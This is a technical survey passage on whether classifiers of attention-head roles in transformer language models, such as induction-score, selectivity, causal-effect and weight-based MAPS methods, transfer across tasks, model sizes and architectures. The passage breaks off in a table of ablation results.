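# Do classifiers of attention-head roles transfer across tasks, model sizes and architectures?

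## Attention heads, their roles, and what it means for a label to transfer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which stack attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while MLP layers process each position separately. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total. Models with a few billion parameters often have around a thousand.

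Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's weights and internal activity which algorithm produces a given behaviour. They have given many attention heads role names, such as "induction head" or "name-mover head". A role is a short description of what a head does. To find the heads that have a given role, researchers measure a signature of it, which may be an attention pattern, a property of the weights, the effect of removing the head, or a numerical profile that a second network has learned. They then apply a rule that turns the measurement into a label. Any such rule, hand-written or learned, is a role classifier.

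Most role classifiers were developed on a few models and artificial prompts. A classifier transfers if it still labels heads correctly on a task or model not used to build it, without being modified. Transfer involves at least five separate questions, and distinguishing them requires some knowledge of what heads compute.

### What a head computes

A transformer keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and every head and MLP block reads from it and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, which are scores for each possible next token, with higher scores for more likely tokens.

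Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote the usual description of attention so that each head appears as an independent unit. At position $i$, a head's output is

$$\text{out}_i=\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j\right)$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The QK matrix (for "query" and "key") scores how well each earlier position matches the current one, and the softmax turns those scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These are the attention weights $A_{ij}$. The OV matrix ("output" and "value") turns whatever sits at position $j$ into what the head will write. The head adds up these contributions, each scaled by its attention weight, and the total goes into the residual stream at position $i$. (The formula leaves out a constant scaling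 factor inside the softmax.)

A head's QK circuit determines where it reads, its OV circuit determines what it writes when it reads there, and the two can vary independently. Two heads with identical attention patterns can therefore push the prediction in opposite directions, and a classifier that uses only attention patterns cannot distinguish them.

In the sequence A B ... A, an induction head predicts B as the next token. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends from B to the token just before it and writes the information "preceded by A" into B's residual stream. At the second A, the induction head forms its query from A, and its QK matrix gives a high score to any position whose key carries "preceded by A", so most of the attention goes to B. The OV matrix then copies B by turning its vector into an output that raises B's logit, and the head adds this output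 to the residual stream at the second A. The procedure doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, so it works even on random ones. If A has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token and writes almost nothing, a pattern called an attention sink.

An induction head of this kind needs the previous-token head's output, which is why Elhage and colleagues found such heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) switched to a purely behavioural definition, because analysing weights gets much harder in large models with MLP layers. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time, and its output must raise that token's logit. Even the best-understood role therefore has two definitions, one by mechanism and one by behaviour, and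 the two may not pick out the same heads in every model.

### How several roles fit together in one circuit

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour. Most later work on roles refers back to the circuit described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

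The rule the model appears to follow is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output what remains. Wang and colleagues traced it to 26 heads in seven classes, working backwards from the output. In the order in which information flows, the circuit runs like this:

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write down where it stood.
- Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it, "went".
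- Induction heads, also acting at the second "John", use that information to attend to "went". Here they do not serve to predict "went". Their output works as a second signal that "John" is a repeat, and of where the earlier one was.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the last token, "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up the signals left there, and change the queries of the name-mover heads so that these avoid "John".
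- Name-mover heads also act at "to". They attend to names, now mostly "Mary", and copy the name they attend to into the prediction.

Negative name-mover heads attend the way name-movers do but lower the logit of the name. Wang and colleagues guess that this keeps the model from being overconfident when it is wrong. Backup name-mover heads do little of the copying until researchers disable the regular name-movers, and then they take it over. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name-movers at once, the gap between the two names' logits shrank by only 5%.

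With all heads outside it switched off, the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit gap. It did less well on harder tests. A search for the most damaging sets of heads to remove found sets whose removal left the circuit's logit gap differing from the full model's by up to 87% of the original gap. Many of those sets included heads from several of the seven classes. The analysis also excluded the MLP layers, although the model cannot do the task without those after the first layer. The original role labels are therefore good but incomplete for the original model and task, which limits how accurately any test based on them can measure transfer.

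Three more roles come from other tasks. The first is the successor head, which turns an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) identifies these heads from their OV matrix together with the embedding and the first MLP layer, without using attention patterns.

Function-vector heads matter when a prompt gives a few worked examples of a task, such as pairing words with their opposites, and leaves the last one open. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a few heads carry a summary of the task. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they took the ten heads with the largest causal effect, averaged each head's output over prompts for one task, and summed the averages into a single vector. Adding this vector to prompts with no examples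 raised average accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only questions the model gets right when it sees examples. These heads mostly attend to the answers in the earlier examples, much like induction heads, but not all of them show the induction pattern on repeated tokens.

Retrieval heads fetch facts from long documents. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long irrelevant text, asked a question about it, and looked for heads that attended most strongly to the same token the model was writing at that moment. This definition is strict, and *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that it can miss heads that find relevant passages by meaning without copying them word for word.

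These names are based on different kinds of evidence. "Successor" describes what a head's weights do to a token, "retrieval" its attention during generation, and "function-vector" its causal effect. "S-inhibition" describes a head's relation to other heads, so the label hardly makes sense in a model that has no name-mover heads to inhibit.

### Ablation and activation patching

An attention pattern shows where a head reads, but the rest of the model may not use what the head writes. To test whether a head matters, researchers can intervene by ablation, replacing the head's output with something uninformative and measuring how the model's answers change. The crudest version, zero ablation, sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation, possibly because later layers rely on the head's average output as a constant. They instead used mean ablation, replacing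 each output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This removes information about which name the head was handling but preserves the information that it was handling a name.

Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces an output with the one from a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure that uses two prompts differing in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the internal activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one chosen activation overwritten by its saved counterpart. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Repeating this across layers and heads shows where the information is. Wang and colleagues introduced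 a variant, path patching, that restricts the change to the direct route from one component to another. They used it to find that S-inhibition heads act on the name-movers' queries.

The direction of patching affects which heads appear to matter. Putting activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, and putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring either one brings the answer back. A researcher who ran only the first test would conclude that neither head matters. Backup name-movers create roughly this situation. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that some damage usually remains visible despite backups, and cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining damage can be much smaller, as the 5%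 drop in the IOI circuit shows.

A large drop in performance proves little without a comparison, because removing any eight heads may lower performance. The usual remedy is a matched-random control, which ablates the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) used one to test the link between previous-token and induction heads. In Pythia 1B, an open research model, ablating eight previous-token heads lowered accuracy on an artificial induction test from 4.05% to zero, while accuracy with the random control was 4.40%. The A B ... A mechanism predicts this difference. However, the starting accuracy was very low, and in a second model, OLMo 1B, it was only 1%, which left hardly any room for a drop.

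*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) treats this sort of floor as a standard trap. Before treating a single-head ablation as causal evidence, it requires a check that the code removes what it should, a continuous measure that has not hit its floor or ceiling, and matched controls on data not used to choose the heads. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the five heads with the largest effects passed, beating both random and layer-matched controls with 1,000 draws each. The evidence that those heads were specific to copying did not hold up well, however, so a head that matters for a task may not have the role its label names.

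### Designs that change what a head is

GPT-2 uses multi-head attention, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values. According to *HydraHead* (2026), modern large models mostly use grouped-query attention. *GQA* (2023) defines this as dividing the query heads into groups that each share one key head and one value head. Each head still has its own queries and output weights, so heads in the same group can attend to different positions and write different outputs. But they are not as separate as GPT-2's heads, because changing a shared key or value affects the whole group. Their QK matrices also share a factor, as do their OV matrices, which could matter for any classifier that compares weights.

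Mixture of experts replaces an MLP block with many, and each token passes through only a few of them. The attention heads keep their form, so every attention-based score can still be computed, but their input changes because different tokens have passed through different MLP blocks.

### Weak and strong universality

The usual reason to expect a label to transfer is the universality hypothesis, which predates most work on language-model heads. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed it for image-recognition networks in *Zoom In*, claiming that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in several separately trained networks, but called this evidence anecdotal. They wrote that researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features if the hypothesis held in its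 strongest sense, but would have to concentrate on a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year" if it were mostly false.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, split the universality hypothesis in two. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that models share common principles but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. To test these, they trained small networks to combine two elements of a finite group (for example, to apply one reordering of five objects after another). The networks consistently learned the same general method, which was to turn each element into a matrix, multiply the matrices, and read off the answer. But several families of matrices work for any given group, and which families a network used, how many, and in what order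 it learned them varied with the random starting weights and the training settings.

That is evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. It comes from tiny networks on a task with a known set of possible solutions, so it applies to language models only as an analogy. Still, it shows what partial transfer could look like, with the same kinds of parts in every model but in different numbers and arrangements.

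### Five questions about transfer

When someone reports that a role "transfers" to a new model, the claim could be an answer to any of the following.

- Does the role exist in the new model? Imagine a model that completes the Mary and John sentence correctly although none of its heads copies names at the last position.
- Does the same score find it? Imagine a model that has name-movers but splits every name into two tokens, so that a score built for one-token names comes out near zero for all heads.
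- Does the same threshold work? Imagine that induction heads score above 0.4 in the old model and around 0.25 in the new one: they still rank first, but a cutoff of 0.4 returns an empty list.
- Does it sit in a similar place? Imagine a role that appears halfway up a 12-layer model and in the first few layers of a 48-layer one.
- Does removing it do the same damage? Imagine two models with equally clear induction heads, where ablation reduces copying to chance in one and barely changes it in the other because further heads take over.

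Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks in what respects two circuits can count as the same and gives a similar list. It includes function, position, the point in training at which a component appears, its relations to other components, and its location in the space of weights. Trott treats function as the minimum standard and the rest as supporting evidence. He also notes that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 3 in one model to correspond to head 3 in another. "A similar place" can therefore only mean a similar layer or relative depth.

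The threshold question matters because the cutoffs in use are conventions. Gould and colleagues count a head as a successor head if it gets more than half of their test tokens right, while Wu and colleagues require a retrieval score of only 0.1. There is no theoretical basis for keeping either cutoff the same when the model changes.

The questions about existence and about the score are the hardest to keep apart. Often the only evidence that a new model contains, say, induction heads is that some of its heads have high induction scores, which assumes the score is valid in that model. Checking that assumption takes a second kind of evidence, usually ablation. But ablation can understate a head's importance where backups exist, and it can also flag heads that matter for some other reason. Under strong universality, we would expect the answer to all five questions to be "yes", at least for similarly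 trained models. Weak universality gives little reason to expect a "yes" beyond the first.

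## Finding roles from attention patterns and ablation

The most common role classifier detects induction heads. It needs no labelled data and runs on any transformer whose attention weights the researcher can read, so applying it to a new model takes little work. Determining how far to trust its labels is harder.

### The induction score

Olsson and colleagues turn their behavioural definition into two scores, each averaged over ten test sequences. For the first, called prefix matching, they draw 25 random tokens, leave out the most and least common ones, repeat the sequence four times and put a start-of-sequence token in front. Grammar and general knowledge don't help a model predict random tokens, so copying from an earlier repeat is almost the only useful strategy. The score is the average attention a head pays, from each repeated token, to the token that followed its earlier copy. If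 $n$ random tokens appear twice in a row, this is

$$s_h=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}A_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

where $A$ holds the head's attention weights. The earlier copy of token $i$ sits at position $i-n$, and the token after it at $i-n+1$. A score of 1 means that all of the head's attention goes where induction needs it.

Small choices change the scale. With four copies, a token in the last copy has three earlier counterparts, and even a perfect head has to divide its attention among them. If the score averages over all of those attention weights, as the appendix to the Olsson paper describes it, the maximum is 0.5. (The appendix is also inconsistent about the target position. Anyone reimplementing the score should use the token after the earlier copy.)

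The second score measures copying. Olsson and colleagues convert a head's output directly into logits, subtract the mean and keep only the logits that increased. The score is the attended token's share of the total increase, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. It covers only the head's direct effect on the output, so a head that acts through later heads can score low. They forgot to include the start-of-sequence token in this test, and note that some heads that match prefixes on real text get abnormally low scores without it. Presumably those heads attend to the first token by default.

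The last step in listing induction heads is to choose a cutoff. Olsson and colleagues kept both scores continuous and didn't set one. They found that the scores separate heads less sharply in their full-size models than in their small ones, so any cutoff is more arbitrary in the models people care about most. They checked the scores against the heads' weights only in small models without MLP layers.

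Neel Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* shows that the attention half of the test is easy to apply to different models. Nanda fed repeated random tokens to about 40 open models, including small ones he had trained for interpretability work. He measured each head's average attention from a token to the one that followed its previous occurrence, then drew a heatmap for each model with one cell per head. The mosaic has no copying score, cutoff or ablation, so it doesn't show whether a high score means the same thing in every model.

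### Name-movers that pass the induction test

A high score can mislead even in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had already traced the IOI circuit by other means. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay based on research at Redwood Research, reports that heads 9.6 and 9.9 (layer 9, heads 6 and 9, counting from zero) rank in the top 10% on both prefix matching and copying. So do heads 5.5 and 6.9. A top-10% cutoff, which covers about 14 of the model's 144 heads, would label all four as induction heads.

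In the IOI circuit, only heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 are name-movers. The Mary and John sentence contains "went to the store", so at its final "to", an induction head should attend to the "the" that followed the earlier "to" and predict "the" again. The name-movers attend to "Mary" instead.

The essay suggests that some heads do fairly complicated processing on ordinary text and fall back on induction when random tokens remove everything else they could use. This suspicion hasn't been tested directly, but it fits these two heads. Whether they count as false positives depends on what the label is for. They meet the behavioural definition of induction heads because they perform induction on random tokens, but the label doesn't describe what they do in the sentence.

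The essay adds that a high score doesn't reveal the mechanism either. A head could match a longer prefix, attending to B only when both X and A came before it, which would require more than a simple previous-token head. In a comment below the essay, its author also reports heads in GPT-2 small that depend heavily on distant context but have low induction scores. It was unclear what those heads do.

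### Xu's three-step recipe

An obvious improvement is to check whether the model relies on the heads the score picks out. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Yongzhong Xu first applies a filter that doesn't depend on any particular role, then combines an attention score with ablation. Xu tests on 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens. In each, a pair A B appears once and A returns at the end, where the model should predict B. Xu takes all measurements at the second A.

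The first step asks how much a head's output varies with the input. Xu collects a head's outputs on all 2,000 sequences into a matrix and computes its singular values $\sigma_i$, which show how much of the output lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is then

$$PR=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

This is roughly the number of directions the head uses. A head that writes the same vector whatever it reads has a PR of 1, and one that writes equally in 20 directions has a PR of 20. To rank heads, Xu adds this up over training checkpoints $t$:

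$$I=\sum_t \max(PR_t-1,\,0)\;\Delta\log(\text{tokens}_t)$$

Heads whose output depends on content for much of training rank highest. Many models have no public training checkpoints. For these, Xu suggests measuring PR on several subsets of the data at the final checkpoint.

A high PR doesn't show what the head does. In a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-type model, Xu removed six highly ranked heads and accuracy on the induction test fell from 16.1% to 0.85%, compared with 10.6% for a random control. Only three of the six were induction heads, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The other three were previous-token heads, and removing any one of those lowered it by at most one point. The filter also misses many induction heads in larger models. In Pythia 410M, only three of the 11 heads with strong induction attention were among the top 30 by PR.

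So the second step, the attention screen, does most of the work. For every head, Xu measures attention to six kinds of target: the induction target, the previous token, an earlier copy of the current token, the first token, the current token itself, and the tokens two to five places back. The paper gives the score, called selectivity, as

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\text{attention to the target}}{1/(T-k)}$$

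where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context and $k$ the number of target positions. It compares a head's attention to the target with what even attention would put there. Xu gives a head the label of its highest-scoring pattern if that score is at least 30×. To count as part of the induction circuit, a head needs an induction selectivity of at least 50×. The previous-token circuit requires 100×, because scores for that pattern run much higher.

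The third step zero-ablates all selected heads together and compares the damage with a matched-random control and with the effect of removing every head in the same layers.

Ablation tests whether the heads matter, but it cannot confirm their label. In all three of Xu's billion-parameter models, removing the previous-token heads damages induction about as much as removing the induction heads does, and in Pythia 1B the two sets have no heads in common. Either set would therefore pass an ablation test for "the heads that induction needs", and only their attention patterns distinguish them.

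### Carrying the 50× threshold to other models

Xu chose a cutoff of 50× on Pythia 410M, where removing the 11 heads above it reduced accuracy from 3.7% to zero. Xu then applied the same cutoff to two ordinary transformers, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and to OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Afterwards, Xu checked the choice by trying cutoffs of 2×, 10×, 30×, 50× and 100× on each model.

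| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads at 50× or more | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Accuracy before ablation | 4.05% | 1.00% | 4.80% |
| Accuracy without those heads | 0.25% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Accuracy without random heads | 4.40% | 2.20% | 1.30% |
| Share of the accuracy removed at 50× | 94% | 95% | 100% |
| Best cutoff | 10–30× (11 to 6 heads) | 100× (2 heads) | 30–50× (4 heads) |

At face value, the cutoff transfers fairly well. Chosen on one model, it captures nearly all of the effect in three others, including one with a different architecture. But the best cutoff still varies by a factor of three to ten. In Pythia 1B, the 50× rule misses three of the six heads that pass at 30×, though ablating those three happens to add little to the damage.

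These percentages are based on very few correct predictions, though. OLMo's 1.00% accuracy on 2,000 sequences is 20 correct predictions, and its 95% drop is a fall from 20 to 1. The other two models start from 81 and 96. These rates are still far above chance, since Xu drew B from about 9,900 tokens. Accuracy may be low partly because a single earlier A gives a model little evidence that the sequence is repeating, whereas the test by Olsson and colleagues repeats the whole sequence.

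The controls are less reliable than they appear in the table. In OLMoE, removing four random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy from 4.80% to 1.30%, so removing the induction heads lowered it only 1.4 times as much. Xu attributes this to those layers containing many heads with related jobs, which is plausible but untested. The controls in the table also come from a single random draw per model.

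Xu later repeated the controls for the larger sets of heads selected at 10×, with eight more draws. In OLMo the results stayed between 0.75% and 1.95%. In Pythia 1B, where the baseline was 4.05%, they ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%, and the original draw had given 36.05%. One random set of 11 heads did 84% of the damage of removing the real ones, while another made the model nearly nine times as accurate. Xu tried several explanations and none held up. Pythia 1B seems able to copy much better than its 4% accuracy suggests, with other heads usually suppressing that ability. If so, accuracy on this test is a poor measure of the ability the induction heads are supposed to provide, and the 94% figure deserves less confidence than the other two.

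### What 50× means in practice

Whether a head passes a 50× selectivity cutoff depends on the length of the prompt as well as on the head. With one target position, the published formula gives a selectivity of the attention weight times $T-1$. The table shows how much attention a head needs to pass each cutoff.

| Prompt length | 30× | 50× | 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.61 | impossible | impossible |
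| 256 tokens | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 1,024 tokens | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Using the same cutoff on prompts of a different length in effect changes the definition of the role. At 256 tokens, the length Xu used, an induction head has to put about a fifth of its attention on the right token to pass. At 1,024 tokens, a twentieth is enough. At 50 tokens, no head can pass, because the highest possible score is 49.

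The published formula also can't have produced the published scores. It caps selectivity at $T-k$, or 255 for these sequences, yet Xu reports induction scores of up to 681× in the 124-million-parameter model and a previous-token score of about $10^8$ in Pythia 1B. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) also scored heads in Pythia 1B against randomly chosen target positions to see how high a meaningless score could get. The highest was 767×, again with 256-token sequences.

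The scores in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) make sense if Xu divided by the attention a head actually pays to other positions. The clearest evidence is from a search for successor heads, using prompts of about five tokens, in which a head scored 9.5 with 7% of its attention on the target and 91% on the token before it. The published formula gives at most 0.3 for that head. But if the baseline excludes both of those tokens, the remaining 2% is spread over three positions, about 0.7% each, and 7% divided by 0.7% is about 10. This is an inference from the reported figures, but averaging over all four positions other than the target would again give 0.3.

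A measured baseline removes the cap, so short prompts are no longer a problem, but a head can then score highly with very little attention on the target. For example, a head might put 98% of its attention on the first token, 1% on the induction target, and the last 1% on about 250 other positions. The published formula gives it an induction score of 2.6. If the baseline leaves out the first token, the score is about 250, which passes the 50× cutoff. Such a head might still matter, since it gets almost no useful information from the first token, but its score is no longer a good measure of where it attends. This would also explain the high scores for random targets. In the finished Pythia 1B, the highest was 482×, compared with 182× for the model's best real induction head. Xu attributes this to isolated cases where the position a head attended to most happened to be the random target, and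 recommends using the 99th percentile of the random scores as a noise floor rather than the maximum. The 99th percentile stayed between 1.4× and 2.1× throughout training.

### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are very common in these models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* puts 54% of the heads in Pythia 1B and 78% of those in OLMo 1B in the first-token class. The threshold is low, since by the published formula 30× at 256 tokens requires only about 12% of a head's attention to go to the first token. But the heads that meet it cause problems for any classifier that labels each head by its highest score.

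A head's highest-scoring attention pattern may not be the one that matters, because attention to a sink adds almost nothing to the head's output. Suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on the first token and 25% on the induction target. It gets the label "sink" because the first token scores highest, although its useful output comes from the 25%. In Pythia 410M, for example, head 14 in layer 11 scores 287× for the first token and 124× for induction, yet removing that head alone halves the model's induction accuracy.

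A head's label can also change when attention sinks change. As OLMo 1B trained, the share of its heads in the first-token class jumped from 7.4% to 70.3% between neighbouring checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens. The model had had induction heads since about 23 billion tokens. Labelling each head by its highest score would show most heads changing roles between those two checkpoints, whether or not their other functions changed. Only the first two layers avoid this problem, because Xu found no first-token heads there at any checkpoint in any of the three models.

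Xu proposes that heads no longer get a single label each. To find induction heads, Xu selects every head with an induction selectivity of at least 50×, even if another pattern scores higher. This recovers heads like the one in Pythia 410M, but sinks can still pass a screen meant for other kinds of heads. When Pythia 1B had to recall which city a person lived in, four of the five heads that Xu selected by attention were mainly sinks, and removing all five raised accuracy from 49% to 86.4%.

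The screen also misses heads that a behaviour needs but that don't show the expected pattern. Head 15 in layer 3 of OLMoE attends to earlier copies of the current token, and its induction selectivity never rose above 1× during training. Yet removing it lowered induction accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, from a baseline of under 5%, while removing random heads from the same layer lowered it by about 0.5 points. The screen detects only the final step of induction, in which a head attends to B, and this head seems to contribute to an earlier step.

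### Selecting heads by their causal effect

Another approach selects heads by their effect on the answer and ignores where they attend. Todd and colleagues found function-vector heads this way. This avoids the problems with sinks and baselines, but a head with a large effect can either help or hurt the right answer.

In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) studied this in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt gives four examples of a hidden rule and then a query, as in "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,". Here a pair gets the label A if its sum is above 7, so the answer is A. One family of Wang's rules compares numbers or sums, as in this example, and the other tests whether the sum is divisible by a given number.

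Wang first looked for heads whose direct contribution to the answer depends on the labels in the examples, which gave 20 to 30 candidates for each model and rule family. The next step used pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules. Wang ran the prompt with the changed rule, restored one head's direct contribution from the original prompt, and measured how far the answer moved back:

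$$d_h=\text{mean}\left(\frac{R^{\text{restored}}_h-R^{\text{changed}}}{R^{\text{original}}-R^{\text{changed}}}\right)$$

$R$ is the log-probability of the originally correct label minus that of the other label. A $d_h$ of 0.1 means the head's direct contribution moves the answer a tenth of the way back. Wang calls heads with a significant effect of at least 0.05 "writers", and those at −0.05 or below "cancellers", because they push towards the wrong label. Across the six combinations of model and rule family there were 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it qualified under both families.

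On 500 new prompts per combination, setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy every time, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Doing the same to the writers lowered it every time, by 0.6 to 23.4 points. The models started with only 55 to 61% accuracy on a choice between two labels. The accuracy results also depend on the method. When Wang replaced outputs with their averages instead of zero, ablating the cancellers changed accuracy by −0.2 to +7.4 points, and ablating the writers improved it on the divisibility rules. The average gap in log-probability is steadier evidence, since it moved in the expected direction under both methods in all six cases.

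The effects of writers and cancellers can offset each other. In Pythia 410M on the comparison rules, removing the writers lowered the gap by 0.25 and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both barely changed it, so a researcher who only ablated both groups together would probably conclude that these heads don't matter.

Ranking heads by the size of their effect, ignoring its sign, also fails because it favors different roles on different tasks. Wang took the 20 heads with the largest effects in each model. On the comparison rules, these lists contained 9 of the 14 cancellers and only 1 of the 27 writers. On the divisibility rules, they contained only 1 of the 13 cancellers and 16 of the 27 writers.

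This shows that a causal score needs a sign before it can support a role label. It doesn't show that existing lists of function-vector heads contain many cancellers. Todd and colleagues rank heads by a signed effect, which should favour writers, and Wang didn't test how far the two selections overlap. Attention patterns are unlikely to distinguish writers from cancellers. Writers put 34 to 52% of their attention on the labels in the examples, and cancellers put 9 to 17 points less there. This is a difference between group averages and is probably too small to sort individual heads.

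A head's label depends on the task, even when it includes the sign of the head's effect. Both groups kept their opposing effects when Wang tested them on the other rule family. But when Pythia 410M had to produce antonyms, removing the heads labelled as cancellers on the comparison rules lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56, so those heads were helping on that task.

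## Reading roles from a head's weights

The labels in the previous section all depend on which prompts the researcher ran. A head's weights are the same for every prompt, so unrepresentative prompts can't skew the labels from a classifier that uses only the weights. Such a classifier also works without running the model. A weight matrix has no obvious connection to words, so most methods connect the two through the model's own vocabulary.

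### How MAPS scores a head

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, built a general classifier of this kind called MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS). For each head they form the matrix

$$M=E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

Each row of $E$ is the vector that represents one vocabulary token at the model's input. $W_{VO}$ is the head's OV matrix, written so that it acts on rows, and $U$ converts the result into logits. $M$ therefore has a row and a column for every token. The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ measures how strongly the head promotes $t$ when it attends to $s$.

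To test for a relation $R$, such as country to capital, they collect a set $D_R$ of known pairs and count how many the head gets right:

$$\phi_R(M)=\frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R}\mathbf{1}\left[t\in \text{top-}k(m_s)\right]$$

Here $m_s$ is the row for token $s$. Suppose we have 20 country-capital pairs and a model with about 50,000 tokens, for which Elhelo and Geva set $k$ to 10. For France, we sort the 50,000 scores in the row for "France" and check whether "Paris" is among the top ten. If the right capital is in the top ten for four of the 20 countries, the score is 4/20 = 0.20. That is above the 15% threshold, so the head gets the label "country to capital", even though it fails for the other 16. The threshold is still far above chance, because a row of random scores would have the right capital in its top ten only once in 5,000 tries.

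A head can have several labels at once. Running the same count on $-M$ finds heads that suppress the target, as negative name-movers suppress names.

### What changes from model to model

Elhelo and Geva applied MAPS to 20 relations in six models: GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. They kept the 15% threshold throughout but had to adjust three other things.

Elhelo and Geva raised $k$ from 10 to 25 for Llama-3.1 because its vocabulary is larger, at about 130,000 tokens, and often has more tokens for the same concept. For "water", they list 13 Llama tokens, including German, French and Spanish ones, and five GPT-2 tokens. The increase keeps $k$ at about 0.02% of the vocabulary. For the two copying relations, they used a stricter $k$ of 1, or 3 for Llama.

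The word pairs also differed between models, because both words must be single tokens. Country to capital has 45 usable pairs with Llama's tokenizer, 43 with GPT-2's and 32 with Pythia's. In the Pythia models, five hits are enough to label a head. Relations with 30 or fewer pairs were excluded, so no model was tested on all 20 relations. The Pythia models were tested on 15 and the Llama models on 19.

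The last adjustment is to the input. In five models, Elhelo and Geva passed the embeddings through the first MLP layer before multiplying by the head's weights, since heads in later layers never receive a raw embedding. They skipped this step in Llama-3.1 70B because the results were better without it. Anyone could apply the rules for $k$ and the pairs to a new model, but deciding whether to use the MLP layer requires some way to check the results there.

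Random matrices rarely reach the 15% threshold. Elhelo and Geva replaced the heads' matrices with random ones that had the same average and spread. In five models, none of the random ones reached 15% on any relation. In GPT-2 xl, five random ones did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads.

### Checking the labels against the running model

To test whether heads behave as their weights suggest, Elhelo and Geva ran prompts such as "This is a document about England". They converted each head's output at the last word into logits and scored these the same way they had scored the weights. They then correlated this score with the weight-based score across all the heads in a model. They did this twice, once forcing each head to attend only to the last word and once letting it attend freely.

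| Relation | Llama-3.1 8B, forced | Llama-3.1 8B, free | Pythia 12B, forced | Pythia 12B, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Word to first letter | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The forced version is an easy test because it uses the same output weights as MAPS. It mainly tests whether the embedding is a good substitute for the vector the head actually receives, which it usually is. The free version also depends on where the head attends, and the drop for name copying in Pythia 12B suggests that many of that model's name-copying heads attend elsewhere on these prompts.

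Some of these correlations depend on few heads. For country to capital, only 19 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1 8B have a weight-based score above zero.

Elhelo and Geva also zero-ablated the highest-scoring heads for each relation, only at the last position of the prompt. The table shows accuracy before and after, with the number of heads removed in brackets.

| Relation | Pythia 12B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B |
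|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 1.00 → 0.24 (150) | 1.00 → 0.13 (70) | 0.99 → 0.05 (205) |
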